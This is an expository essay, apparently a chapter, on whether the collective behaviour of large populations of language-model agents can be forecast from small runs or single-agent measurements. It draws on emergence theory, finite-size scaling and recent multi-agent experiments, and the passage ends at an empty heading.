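On the most cautious view, a designer can find out how strongly a crowd follows the majority only by watching 10,000 agents share the service. A physicist, a philosopher and an economist each made a well-known argument that seems to support this view, but their reasons differ and lead to different advice for the designer.

### Behaviour that nobody thought to look for

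In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepts that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, but rejects the belief that someone who knows these laws can work upwards from them to the behaviour of large things. He argues that large aggregates cannot be understood by "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles", and that each new level of complexity needs its own concepts and research.

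Anderson's examples are objects of increasing size. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with one nitrogen atom above three hydrogens. The laws of physics favour neither orientation, and the nitrogen slips back and forth through the hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts a tenth as often. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and one made by a living organism never switches between its left-handed and right-handed forms. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end, and no natural disturbance would swap them within the age of the universe. Physicists use the term *broken symmetry* when a large object stays in one of two states even though the laws of physics favour neither.

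The majority-following agents in the mean-field model behave in the same way. Small groups of them switch sides now and then, and large groups practically never do. But this behaviour was predicted from the model, so broken symmetry is not in itself beyond calculation. The hard part is thinking of it before anyone has seen it. In 1911, experimenters discovered superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some very cold metals. According to Anderson, physicists took 30 years to explain it after they had every law they needed.

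Once physicists could explain superconductivity, they used the explanation to make new predictions, including an effect that Brian Josephson worked out from theory. Anderson's argument is therefore a good reason to observe the first large systems of a new kind, but a weaker reason to insist on observing every later one. Populations of language-model agents are still new enough for his argument to apply. However, Anderson thought there might be no useful parallel between the physics of simple matter and complex cultural systems.

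### Outcomes that only a simulation can derive

Even someone with all the right concepts may have to work through every step of a system's behaviour. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) calls a property of a whole system *weakly emergent* if simulation is the only way to derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions.

Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. The R pentomino, a pattern of five living cells, is still growing irregularly after 150 steps. It settles after 1,103 steps, in a region of 51 by 109 cells. As far as Bedau knew, nobody could have found this without running the pattern, although the rules are simple and involve no chance. Conway proved that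 patterns in the game can carry out any computation, so no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle.

Bedau admits that nobody has proved that the R pentomino lacks a shortcut, only that people have looked for one and failed. According to *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others object that the definition therefore describes what people can know rather than a feature of the system. The objection makes little practical difference to a designer who needs a forecast soon and has no shortcut.

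But a simulation is a derivation from the parts, as Bedau says. Given the rules and conditions, someone who simulates the system can in principle predict its behaviour with certainty. The argument therefore supports computing all the steps, not releasing the agents to see what happens. Simulating 10,000 agents for 100 rounds takes a million decisions, which may be expensive but puts no real service at risk. The designer still needs to know how users will behave and what other outside conditions will be, and has to run the simulation at full size and for long enough. For example, watching the R pentomino for 150 steps would not have shown that it would stop growing.

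*Emergence and Simulation* (2009) asks whether simulations can be clearly distinguished from other derivations. The mean-field calculation shows the difficulty, because it also reached its answer step by step. But each step involved one average instead of 10,000 decisions, and no more steps were needed once the average stopped changing. Under Bedau's test, taken from earlier work on chaos, the work in a true simulation grows in proportion to how far ahead the forecast goes, so the mean-field calculation counts as a short cut.

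### Patterns without particulars

A simulation also needs the right inputs. In his 1974 Nobel lecture in economics, Hayek argued that people who study complex phenomena can only ever measure some of the facts that matter. He compared this to watching a ball game between players of similar skill. A spectator who knew the state of every player's muscles and attention at each moment could probably predict the result, but no spectator can know all this. Someone who knows the rules can still say what kinds of moves to expect. Hayek thought sciences such as economics can likewise predict general patterns but not particular events.

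In a simple case, a population of agents that follow the majority starts evenly split. The designer can predict that a large majority will form, but not which side it will take. Running a simulation 100 times wouldn't settle this, because about half the runs would end each way. One trial of the real system wouldn't settle it either, because the next trial could go the other way. The designer would have to watch the system in actual use, and would know the winning side only after a few rounds.

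A forecast of a pattern can still be wrong. The prediction of a large majority would fail if the population stayed near an even split. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* distinguishes Hayek's problem with data from a problem with theory, in which a model leaves out so much that even complete data would not give a full explanation. A designer who doesn't know whether a larger crowd changes β has a problem with theory, which more measurements of agents in crowds could reduce.

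Weakly emergent systems can also have predictable patterns. Bedau describes a model by Norman Packard in which agents search for food and pass on their search strategies to their offspring with random changes. Very low rates of change froze the population's strategies, and very high rates kept scrambling good ones. Bedau and colleagues expected that if the rate itself could evolve, it would move towards the boundary between these conditions, and it did. They then scrambled every agent's strategy at once. They had predicted that this would make the rate rise, although they could not have predicted which agents would survive. The rate did rise, and it fell again as the population recovered.

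The designer also needs to forecast only a pattern. They need to know whether enough agents will hold back, but not which ones. Hayek's argument rules out that forecast only if small, unmeasured events could tip the whole population either way.

### A lattice that changes without warning

These arguments all allow a compromise. The designer could run 8 agents, then 16, then 32, and stop when the results no longer change. Physicists often study materials this way, but Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues (2015) prove in *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* that this method can give completely wrong results.

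Their systems are *lattices*, regular grids of particles in fixed positions. Each particle interacts only with its near neighbours, by the same rule everywhere on the grid. A lattice's *ground state* is its state of lowest energy, which it approaches as it cools towards absolute zero. Up to a certain size, the ground state of these lattices is classical, meaning that each particle has a definite state of its own and a list of those states describes the whole. In the ground state of any larger lattice, the particles are entangled, so no such list can describe them.

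The threshold lattice size depends on how many basic states each particle can take. In the examples Bausch and colleagues constructed, it is 15 by 15 for particles with six states, 84 by 84 for seven and 420 by 420 for eight. With nine states, each side is about 33 million units long. With ten, the side length has 36,535 digits, so nobody could ever build or simulate a lattice big enough to show the change.

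The construction has two competing arrangements of particles. In the classical one, the particles' states act as colours that have to match, like the edges of square tiles. In the other, the particles are entangled. Any mixture of the two adds energy, so the whole lattice settles into whichever arrangement has the lower energy. This is the classical one as long as the tiles fit without a flaw.

For seven states, the tiles form rows whose patterns repeat every three, four and seven columns. These cycles all finish together only once every 84 columns, where they form a local pattern that has an energy penalty under the rule. Only smaller lattices can avoid this pattern. In larger ones, the penalty raises the classical arrangement's energy above the entangled one's, so the ground state changes.

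For nine or more states, the tiles instead record the steps of a computer program, and the flaw appears when the program stops. Bausch and colleagues use the programs that run longest before stopping. As the number of states increases, the resulting threshold grows faster than any function a computer could calculate. Therefore, no formula can use the number of states to give a lattice size at which it is always safe to stop testing.

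Physicists can often predict a change like this because the difference between the lowest energy and the next lowest shrinks as the system approaches it. Here that difference stays constant up to the threshold. Real experiments never reach absolute zero, so Bausch and colleagues also prove that the result holds at sufficiently low temperatures. For any given precision of measurement, there is a temperature below which lattices smaller than the threshold are indistinguishable from classical ones. This resembles a physical mechanism for "cooplapse", the made-up property of cooperating below 1,000 agents and collapsing above that number, because every measurement on small lattices fits both "always classical" and "classical up to the threshold".

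### Worst cases and typical cases

The theorem shows that no rule for extrapolating from small sizes is safe for every system, even if the parts are identical and interact only with their neighbours. This worst-case result does not show how common the systems are for which extrapolation fails, which a designer needs to know to decide how much to worry. Similarly, no program can determine for every other program whether it will ever stop, yet programmers usually know whether their own will.

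Bausch and colleagues designed their examples to show this behaviour and chose ones they could solve exactly. They think it is unlikely in the systems physicists usually simulate, such as fluids, and they note that extrapolating from a series of growing sizes has often been very successful. But their examples don't depend on finely tuned forces, and they expect behaviour to become more erratic as the interactions become more complicated.

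The examples need a good deal of precision. If the forces are equally strong, the temperature at which the change remains clearly detectable is more than 8,000 times lower for ten-state particles than for six-state ones. Language-model agents choose partly at random, so they would probably not sustain a pattern that has to match exactly over a long distance.

Limits in the software around the agents are more exact. Suppose the service identifies agents by numbers from 0 to 8,191. Every test with up to 8,192 agents would work, but with one more, two agents would share a number and could use up each other's quota. A language model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so if it receives a report on every other agent, beyond some population size it can't read them all.

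Someone who read the code would find either limit without running 10,000 agents, and someone who knew the tiles' cycles could work out the threshold of 84 with simple arithmetic. The theorem is therefore a much greater problem for someone who relies only on small runs than for someone who knows the mechanism. But knowing the mechanism is not always enough. With the lattices that encode programs, there may be no quicker way to find out when a program stops than to run it.

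### Short cuts

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for shortcuts in all 256 systems of a simple kind. Each system is a row of cells that are 0 or 1, and a rule sets each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Some of these rules produce patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, discarded some of the detail, and searched for a rule that would correctly predict the blocks without simulating the cells.

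They succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. One of the 240, rule 146, produces seemingly random patterns. If each block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, the blocks follow a simple rule. Under that rule, any solid stretch of 1s shrinks from both ends until it disappears.

Prediction was harder than the figure of 240 suggests. Some of the block rules are about as complicated as the originals. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation, has a fully predictable block version, but that version only shows that a certain sequence of five cells never appears after the start. Israeli and Goldenfeld don't know whether the other 16 rules have no shortcut or whether their search was too limited to find one. Still, a system can have some large-scale features that are easy to predict even if it is impossible to predict quickly in every detail. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example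 of the roughly 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules in an office. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule beyond a few collisions, but engineers can easily predict the pressure.

Computer scientists have also found short cuts that prove a property holds at every size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, study groups of identical agents and look for a *cutoff*, a number of agents for which checking one system shows whether a property holds at all sizes. No method can solve this problem for every system, but theirs works for a defined class. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), they consider properties that may appear only in large groups. For another defined class, their method always determines whether the property holds from some size upward and, if it does, gives such a size.

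Such proofs are possible because, once a system has enough agents, adding another makes no difference that the others can detect. In *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell extend the approach to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. In their example, agents guard a colony or rest, and resting restores an agent's health only if at least one agent is on guard, so one guard has the same effect as a hundred. In all the systems they cover, agents can detect which actions others have taken but not how many others took them.

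The designer's service is different, because whether it becomes overloaded depends on how many agents use it at once. The agents' choices are also partly random. Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* presents a method for groups of agents that act probabilistically, which can settle some cases but not all. If the service enforced a fixed quota for each agent, the designer might be able to prove that no agent ever exceeds its quota, whatever the population size, but a proof that total use stays within capacity would have to account for the number of agents.

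## Do results from small groups hold in large ones?

The designer cannot yet prove how heavily 10,000 agents will load the service, so the next best evidence would come from testing groups of several sizes. Recent experiments have run the same language models in groups of many sizes, and the effect of size varied. As they grew, one kind of population became more predictable, another lost the ability to agree, and a third stopped cooperating.

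### A naming game at many sizes

The word-matching task that Flint and colleagues used is a *naming game*, which researchers also play with people to study how conventions form. Agents are paired at random, and both choose one of two words at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent then learns what the other picked, and it remembers its last five interactions. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population. Flint and colleagues did not tell the models that a population existed. They described a game between Player 1 and Player 2 and asked what Player 1 should do.

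Asking a language model for every choice would cost too much in a large population. But an agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. The team therefore extracted the model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory, and simulated agents that chose with those probabilities. To check this method, they also ran the models directly in three cases, with 20 to 50 runs at each size, and the results matched closely. They studied four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, such as "her" and "his" or "short" and "tall".

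As the number of agents grew, a larger share of the runs that reached agreement settled on the same word in each pair, until all of them did. A single GPT-4o agent with no memory had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups agreed on "African" in 59.9 per cent of runs with three agents, 72.0 per cent with ten, 98.1 per cent with 100 and 100 per cent (to three figures) with 1,000.

The population size at which the winner became certain varied widely. Two agents were enough for Llama with "short" and "tall", while QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White" needed about 10,000. So even within this one game, a population large enough for one test can be too small for another.

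Luck makes the outcome uncertain in small groups. Among three agents, a couple of early matches can fill everyone's memory with the same word, and the run soon ends. In a large population, the same matches affect only a few agents, so over thousands of interactions a slight tendency of the model to drift towards one word can determine the outcome. The uncertainty with three agents is a *finite-size effect*, meaning behaviour that appears only because a population is small and fades as it grows.

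Someone who had seen only groups of three, and assumed that size made no difference, would have given "African" a 60 per cent chance in a population of 1,000. They would have picked the right favourite but been badly wrong about the odds. For Llama, which switched from "straight" to "gay" at six agents, they would have got even the favourite wrong. The designer's groups of eight would have been just large enough to show the switch.

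However, Llama populations choosing between "less" and "more", or between "old" and "young", reached agreement less often beyond a certain size. With "less" and "more", whichever word leads, a small minority using the other tends to grow, so a large population stays mixed, though a small one can still reach agreement by chance. Anyone who tested only small Llama groups on these words would have expected large ones to agree too.

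### A list that grows with the group

De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a much wider view, with a list of every other agent's current opinion. The agents started evenly split between two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z", and reconsidered one at a time. They had no memory and no reward for agreeing.

In one demonstration, 150 Llama 3 70B agents each had about ten chances to reconsider. Whenever a group failed to agree in that time, the experimenters divided it by opinion and repeated the process with each part. The groups kept splitting until they were small, and one with 25 agents quickly became unanimous.

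For nine of the ten models, an agent's chance of adopting an opinion closely followed the tanh curve from the mean-field calculation, where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. For most models, β fell once groups became large enough. Each model therefore had a critical size, the population at which the collective outcome changes qualitatively.

Accounts of these sizes differ. The final version of the study appeared in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. According to ScienceAlert, this version keeps the limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, and gives a limit of around 1,000, possibly more, for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest tested.

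These limits apply to unanimity, which is a demanding standard. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group will reach it quickly only if β is greater than about ½ ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. When everyone else agrees, a single agent dissents with a probability of about e<sup>−2β</sup>, so a group of N agents has about N × e<sup>−2β</sup> dissenters at a typical moment. Unanimity becomes rare once that number exceeds one, which happens when β falls below about ½ ln N. The β required is 1.7 for 30 agents, 3.5 for 1,000 and 4.6 for 10,000.

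Growth therefore makes unanimity harder because it weakens each agent's tendency to follow the majority and adds potential dissenters. But a group just above its critical size may still be close to agreement. With β = 1.7, the mean-field equation gives a majority of about 96 per cent. That is enough for a designer who needs 90 per cent of the agents to hold back, but not for one who needs every agent to make the same choice. The majority disappears only when β falls below 1.

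### Why agents follow a large crowd less closely

De Marzo and colleagues tested whether the models were simply losing count. They showed each model a mixed sequence of two letters, each making up 40 to 60 per cent of the total, and asked which was more frequent. GPT-4o was right 82.5 per cent of the time with 51 letters and 76 per cent with 501. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 82.5 to 93 per cent. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well as GPT-4o, although it could not follow the majority even in groups of 20. The team concluded that the weakening came from the social wording of the task, not just from poor counting.

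In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) argues that the limit comes from how agents perceive a weak majority. Itkin put the same question about opinions to six models, most of them newer. All six followed a 75–25 majority at every group size. As the group grew, the response to narrower majorities weakened in GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, but not in DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. When Itkin added the exact number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's instructions, its response no longer weakened with group size.

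This is good evidence that GPT-4o would follow a narrow majority in a large group if it knew about it. It isn't conclusive because, as Itkin acknowledges, the extra sentence also made the instructions longer and drew attention to the numbers. GPT-4o also showed no decline with group size when Itkin asked it only which opinion was more common. Together with the letter test, this suggests that GPT-4o can usually find the majority when asked to, but doesn't reliably do so before choosing its own opinion.

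Itkin also defines failure differently, as the point where β falls to 1 and the majority disappears. GPT-4o reaches this critical size at about 900 agents, whereas De Marzo and colleagues' figure of 80 marks the end of unanimity. Itkin adds that the new measurements probably overestimate β in small groups, so the two figures would not match exactly anyway. The two standards give very different results for DeepSeek. Its β stayed at about 1.9, so it has no critical size by Itkin's standard. By De Marzo and colleagues' standard, DeepSeek agents would stop reaching unanimity in groups above about 45, even though about 97 per cent of them would still agree in a group of any size.

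The models with the lowest limits date from 2024, and two of the newer ones identified the majority correctly every time, at every size Itkin tested. The designer should therefore not assume that a limit of, say, 30 or 80 applies to a current model.

### Strategies that worked for four players

The agents in both of these experiments only had to agree. Willis and colleagues studied games in which each player has a reason to let the others down. They simulated users who copied successful peers, and they also tested the strategies without copying. For the test without copying, they drew groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 from the strategies that one model had written. They tried every mixture of public-spirited and selfish strategies, with 200 random draws for each.

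In the resource game, players harvest a shared stock either with restraint or intensively. A full stock grows back completely if everyone shows restraint, and disappears for good if everyone harvests intensively in the same round. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix of strategies. In groups of 64, they scored only 50 per cent even when all of them were public-spirited. Public-spirited strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini did well together at every group size. A tester who used only groups of four would have chosen Gemini as the safest of the three models, which would have been the wrong choice for a large group of public-spirited agents.

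The rules of the game alone do not explain this. If the same share of players show restraint, the stock recovers to the same level and each player receives the same harvest in a group of four as in a group of 64. The strategies must therefore combine differently in larger groups.

Willis and colleagues do not identify the cause, but they noticed that the strategies reacted mainly to how much of the stock remained. Suppose that every player shows restraint only while the stock is completely full, and slips 5 per cent of the time. Four players would get through a round without a slip 81 per cent of the time, but 64 players would do so only 4 per cent of the time. A rule that tolerates no mistakes can therefore look excellent in a small group, where most rounds pass without a mistake.

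Copying made large groups worse for another reason. If half of all users choose public-spirited agents, about one in 16 random groups of four will have only public-spirited agents. Its members will do well, and other users will copy them. A group of 64 will practically never be entirely public-spirited, so selfish agents can nearly always benefit from the restraint of others. At the end of the simulations, 56 per cent of users in the resource game had public-spirited agents when groups had four members, compared with 19 per cent when groups had 64.

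These players could not communicate, and their strategies were fixed before each game began. Agents that can negotiate or punish one another might do better in large groups. So the results are a reason not to assume that cooperation will continue as a group grows, but they don't show that it usually fails.

### What the agents could see

Differences in what each agent could see explain much of the contrast between the naming game and the opinion game. In the naming game, an agent sees one partner at a time and remembers five interactions, whether the population has three members or 10,000, so its individual response is the same by construction. Adding agents reduces the role of luck and makes the model's underlying tendency more visible. That tendency was towards agreement for most word pairs, but away from it for the two exceptional Llama pairs.

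In the opinion game, by contrast, each new agent adds a line to every other agent's instructions. De Marzo and colleagues kept the model fixed, but an agent could respond differently to a 55 per cent majority in a list of 1,000 than in a list of 30. Results from small groups may therefore not hold in large ones. Flint and colleagues draw the same distinction between their own agents, which have local information, and De Marzo and colleagues' agents, which have global information.

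Willis and colleagues' players fall between these two cases. They saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round and, in the resource game, the state of the stock. That information takes up no more space in a large group, but one player's effect on the stock is harder to see. A single intensive harvester reduces a full stock to 84 per cent in a group of four, which anyone watching the stock will notice, but leaves it above 99 per cent in a group of 64.

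The experiments also differed in their rewards, memories and tasks, so what the agents could see may not be the whole explanation. Itkin's added count comes closest to a direct test because it changed little except what the agent knew, but it covered only one model whose response had been weakening.

The designer can still use the distinction. If each agent receives a list of what all the others are doing, runs with eight agents are weak evidence of how it will handle a list of 9,999. If it receives a single percentage showing how busy the service is, its instructions have the same form at every size. But one agent among eight can move that percentage by 12.5 points, while one among 10,000 can move it by only 0.01 points, so readings in the large system will be steadier than in any the designer has tested.

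### Extrapolating from a series of sizes

Results from two group sizes can be far more useful than results from one. For example, "African" won 59.9 per cent of runs in GPT-4o populations of three agents and 72.0 per cent in populations of ten. If every tenfold increase in the number of agents adds the same number of percentage points, "African" should win about 95 per cent of runs with 100 agents. If its rival's chances instead shrink by the same proportion with each extra agent, "African" should win 99.7 per cent. It actually won 98.1 per cent, so either prediction would have been far closer than assuming no change.

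Physicists developed a systematic version of this reasoning, called *finite-size scaling*, to study materials. They measure the same quantity at several system sizes, look for a simple rule relating it to N, and use that rule to estimate its value in larger systems.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulated financial market of 100 to 2,000 agents. The agents exchanged messages and traded, while a harmful minority tried to inflate a price by spreading misleading information. A run counted as a collapse if this information both reached much of the population and severely disrupted prices or the ease of trading. The team looked for the share of harmful agents that gave a collapse a 50% chance, using 12 runs per condition at each of six population sizes.

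A market of 100 agents collapsed when 4.7 per cent of them, or about five, were harmful. This result alone could not show whether a larger market would collapse at the same number of harmful agents or at the same share. For 2,000 agents, that would mean either five harmful agents or 94. The actual number was 44, or 2.2 per cent. It therefore took more harmful agents to collapse the larger market, but they made up a smaller share of it.

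Across the six sizes, the critical share fell roughly in proportion to N<sup>−0.22</sup>, with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent from about −0.28 to −0.15. If the same rule continued to hold, a market of 10,000 agents would have an even chance of collapsing with about 150 harmful agents, or between 140 and 170 given the uncertainty in the exponent. The result for 100 agents alone would have been consistent with any number from five to 470.

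The series has to be long and precise enough to separate the rival rules. In a smaller comparison, with five sizes up to 1,000 and half as many runs, Zhang and colleagues found an interval of −0.06 to 0.29 for the exponent. That interval includes zero, so the comparison could not rule out a critical share that stays the same at every size.

Their study is better evidence for the method than for how language models behave in large groups, because simple programmed rules controlled most of the agents and a language model controlled only a few. The trend was similar when rules controlled every agent.

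### What a series cannot exclude

The range from 140 to 170 allows for error in estimating the exponent, but not for the possibility that the rule stops working somewhere above 2,000 agents. The lattices and the service that runs out of identification numbers are both cases where a rule stops working at larger sizes.

A series of runs at increasing sizes is also of little help in predicting larger systems if the result never changes. Zhang and colleagues simulated another kind of manipulation, in which agents trade with themselves to create a false impression of activity. Even when 12 per cent of agents did this, the market never collapsed at either of the two sizes tested, so there was no boundary to extrapolate. The designer would have the same difficulty if runs with 8, 16, 32 and 64 agents all produced cooperation.

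It helps to measure something that can change before the outcome does. Zhang and colleagues gave each run a severity score, which rose smoothly while the market was still surviving. The designer could also record how much of the service's capacity was free at the busiest moment. If the free share falls from 40 per cent to 35 and then to 30 each time the group doubles, the trend is a warning that a larger group could run out of capacity, even though every run so far has succeeded.

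Itkin raises a more basic objection to using finite-size scaling on the opinion game. The method is meant for systems whose parts stay the same as their number grows, but in this game β changed with the number of agents. Itkin therefore recommends measuring β at each size instead of fitting one rule to the collective outcomes. This can take much less computation, because an experimenter can show one agent a list of 10,000 invented opinions without running the other agents.

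Interpreting the measurements still requires a theory. Suppose a model's β stayed at 4 in every test up to 1,000 agents. The groups would keep reaching unanimity, and nothing in the results would suggest that larger groups might fail to. But unanimity is likely only while β exceeds ½ ln N, so it would become unlikely above about 3,000 agents.

### Experiments that would settle the question

The most useful next experiment would vary the number of agents separately from the number of opinions each agent sees. In the opinion game, researchers could run 1,000 Llama 3 70B agents but show each of them only 30 randomly chosen opinions. They could also run 30 agents and repeat every opinion until the list had about 1,000 lines. If the length of the list is the problem, the large population should form a strong majority, though probably not a unanimous one, and the small population should have trouble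 agreeing. If the number of agents matters in some other way, the large population should have trouble agreeing even with the shorter lists.

That would explain one kind of failure, but it wouldn't show how often extrapolation works in general. To measure that, researchers would have to run many different systems at a series of sizes, publish a forecast for each system at a population at least ten times larger, and then run the larger version. The share of successful forecasts would be direct evidence of the method's reliability, which neither a worst-case theorem nor a single experiment can provide.

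The designer can start with one such test. Runs with 8, 30 and 100 agents would be enough to forecast how much capacity will remain free with 1,000, and the designer could check the forecast on a copy of the service that no customers use. If the forecast was badly wrong, the designer would have little reason to trust one for 10,000. If it was right, the trend would have held over one tenfold increase and would need to hold over another to reach 10,000 agents.

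## Can a large population be predicted from measurements of single agents?

A designer can run systems of 8, 30 and 100 agents and extrapolate the trend in group behaviour. The designer can also measure how a single agent responds to the readings it would receive in a system of 10,000, then calculate what 10,000 such agents would do together. This second forecast depends heavily on what the designer chooses to measure.

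Flint and colleagues calculated how large populations behave in the naming game when every agent faces the same kind of situation. On a social network, however, one agent may follow three accounts and another a hundred, so researchers have to decide which differences between agents' situations to measure.

### Two contacts in ten, or twenty in a hundred

Baumann and Starnini studied this problem with networks of 1,000 agents, all running on Mistral 7B, a small open model. A randomly chosen fraction of the agents shared a political post at the start. Each of the others learned how many of the accounts it followed had shared the post, then chose whether to share it too. An agent that declined chose again whenever more of the accounts it followed shared the post, and no agent could undo a share. The cascade ended when a round produced no new sharers.

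The measured response f(*m*,*k*) is the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of the *k* accounts it follows have shared it. For each of four posts, Baumann and Starnini queried the model 200 times at every possible *m* for nearly every *k* up to 155, which took about two million queries per post. With 200 answers, each estimated probability has a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points.

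When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once six or seven of them had. An agent with 152 contacts needed about 12 to 18, which is more people but a much smaller fraction. The agents were therefore not responding to the fraction or the number of sharing contacts alone, whereas classic theories of contagion assume that people respond to one or the other. Twenty sharers may look like better evidence of popularity than two, but the measurements don't show why the model behaves this way.

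### From one decision to a cascade

To turn these probabilities into a forecast, Baumann and Starnini first accounted for agents having several chances to share. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of sharing on each occasion has a 27 per cent chance of having shared by the third. They then assumed a value for the fraction of links that lead to agents who have shared, calculated how many agents with each number of contacts would share as a result, and used the result to update the fraction, repeating this until it stopped changing. This is a version of mean-field theory that keeps track of *k*, and it works best on networks with few closed loops.

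They compared the forecasts with full simulations in which the language model made every decision, running 100 cascades from each of up to 12 starting fractions. The forecasts closely matched the simulations for all four posts on three types of network, including in the starting fraction at which a post began to reach at least half of the agents. The worst match was for a post about defunding the police, which spread slightly earlier than predicted.

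Forecasts that ignored *k* did much worse. To make them, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured responses so that 2 contacts out of 10 counted the same as 20 out of 100. In one network, most agents had three to five contacts but a few had more than 100. Only 11 per cent of the agents had ten or more contacts, yet these values of *k* supplied 94 per cent of the weight in the average. The calculation therefore treated ordinary agents as if they were nearly as easy to persuade as the best-connected ones. For the post "Migration must be stopped", the predicted tipping point was 13 per cent of agents sharing at the start when the forecast included *k*, but 1 per cent or less when it used the averaged response.

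The error can also go the other way. On a sparse network where agents had two contacts on average, the averaged response gave an agent a 45 per cent chance of sharing a gun-rights post when one of its three contacts had shared it, but the measured figure was 82 per cent. The averaged forecast therefore missed a cascade that spread from under 2 per cent of the agents to about 73 per cent. The direction of the error depends on the post, so a correction factor calculated from the network alone can't fix it. Weighting each *k* by how many agents have it reduced the average error in the final share from 14 percentage points to 9.

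Measuring one agent in a large crowd doesn't solve the problem either. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response they had measured in an agent with 155 contacts. Every post took over every network from a starting share of 0.5 per cent when they matched agents by the fraction of contacts sharing it, but posts hardly spread when they matched by the number. De Marzo and colleagues' measurements suited their own experiment because every agent in it saw all the others, so they can't simply be carried over to a network where agents see only their contacts.

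### How much of the agreement was guaranteed

Baumann and Starnini describe the close match as expected. The agents in the full simulations used the same model and prompt as the measurements, had no memory, and saw only the post, *m* and *k*. Random draws from f(*m*,*k*) therefore have the same distribution as the agents' answers. The match is good evidence that the network calculation works, but weak evidence that populations of agents are predictable in general. The failure of the averaged response is more informative, because it shows that even in such a simple system, a reasonable-looking choice about what to measure can ruin the forecast.

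The study also used only one small model and one prompt, which told agents to maximise engagement. Agents in real use may have different personas, remember earlier encounters, and see who shared a post and what they wrote. Each addition multiplies the number of situations to test. With ten personas and five memory states, two million queries per post would become 100 million.

Some of these additions may be manageable. In experiments with DeepSeek, Itkin measured how an agent's attitude changed after a series of encounters. Past encounters had about half as much weight as the current one, and only the last few mattered, so a forecaster would not need the agent's whole history.

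Even a complete description of the agents may leave out something important about their surroundings. Itkin also measured how language models trade, and found that they followed trends, copied their peers and tended to sell at a profit. Real markets have more extreme price changes than a bell curve would produce. A simulated market with these traders had almost none until Itkin increased the amount by which each trade moved the price. Itkin could not have worked out the right amount from the traders' answers. The designer likewise has to know both how the service slows down under load and how agents react when it does.

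### Better predictions of agents, worse forecasts of groups

Agents that write to one another are a harder test. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) gave agents in groups of 32 different personas or areas of expertise and had them discuss a mathematics problem or a political statement for eight rounds. Each agent sent its contacts a short message with a position and a reason, and treated some contacts as friendly and others as unfriendly. The team then fitted a formula that used an agent's persona, the question and its contacts' current opinions, but not the wording of their messages, to predict the chance that the agent would hold a given opinion in the next round. They fitted it to group discussions, so the study is not a pure case of measuring agents singly.

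On questions it had not been fitted to, the formula scored 75 to 86 for predicting the next round, on a scale where always predicting no change scores 50. It scored 61 to 77 for predicting all eight rounds from the opening opinions, compared with 53 to 65 for assuming that no agent would ever change its mind. Results were similar for a group of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

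The formula also reproduced how often groups ended in each of five broad outcomes, such as a lasting split or a reversed majority, to within about three to five percentage points on average. It could not reliably predict the outcome of a particular group, partly because of chance. When El and colleagues reran a group with the same personas, question and network, it often ended differently.

A formula that predicts individual agents better may still forecast the group worse. Itkin (2026) reanalysed 9,455 of these discussions in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*. Including contacts' opinions improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of model, question type and test. It also improved group forecasts on new questions overall, though the gain was uncertain when the shape of the network changed too. Adding agents' past opinions improved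 individual predictions in 15 of the 16 cases but did not clearly improve group forecasts.

Itkin highlighted a clear example of the conflict, in which Llama agents discussed political statements on new networks. Including information about an agent's contacts reduced the error in predicting its next opinion by about a fifth, but the error in predicting the group's average opinion, on a scale from −1 to +1, rose from 0.42 to 0.53. A formula that ignored all interaction had an error of only 0.17.

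This can happen because each round of a group forecast starts from the previous round's predictions. If a formula is slightly wrong in the same direction for every agent, the errors don't cancel, and they carry into the next round.

In the model of agents that follow the majority, a small error in measuring single agents can cause a large error in the forecast for the population. Suppose the true strength of majority-following is β = 1.05 and the designer measures it as 0.95. The designer's estimate of how likely an agent is to hold back is then off by at most about two percentage points. But the designer would forecast an even split, while a large population would actually settle with a majority of about 69 per cent, and adding more agents would not correct the forecast.

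### How far gossip reaches

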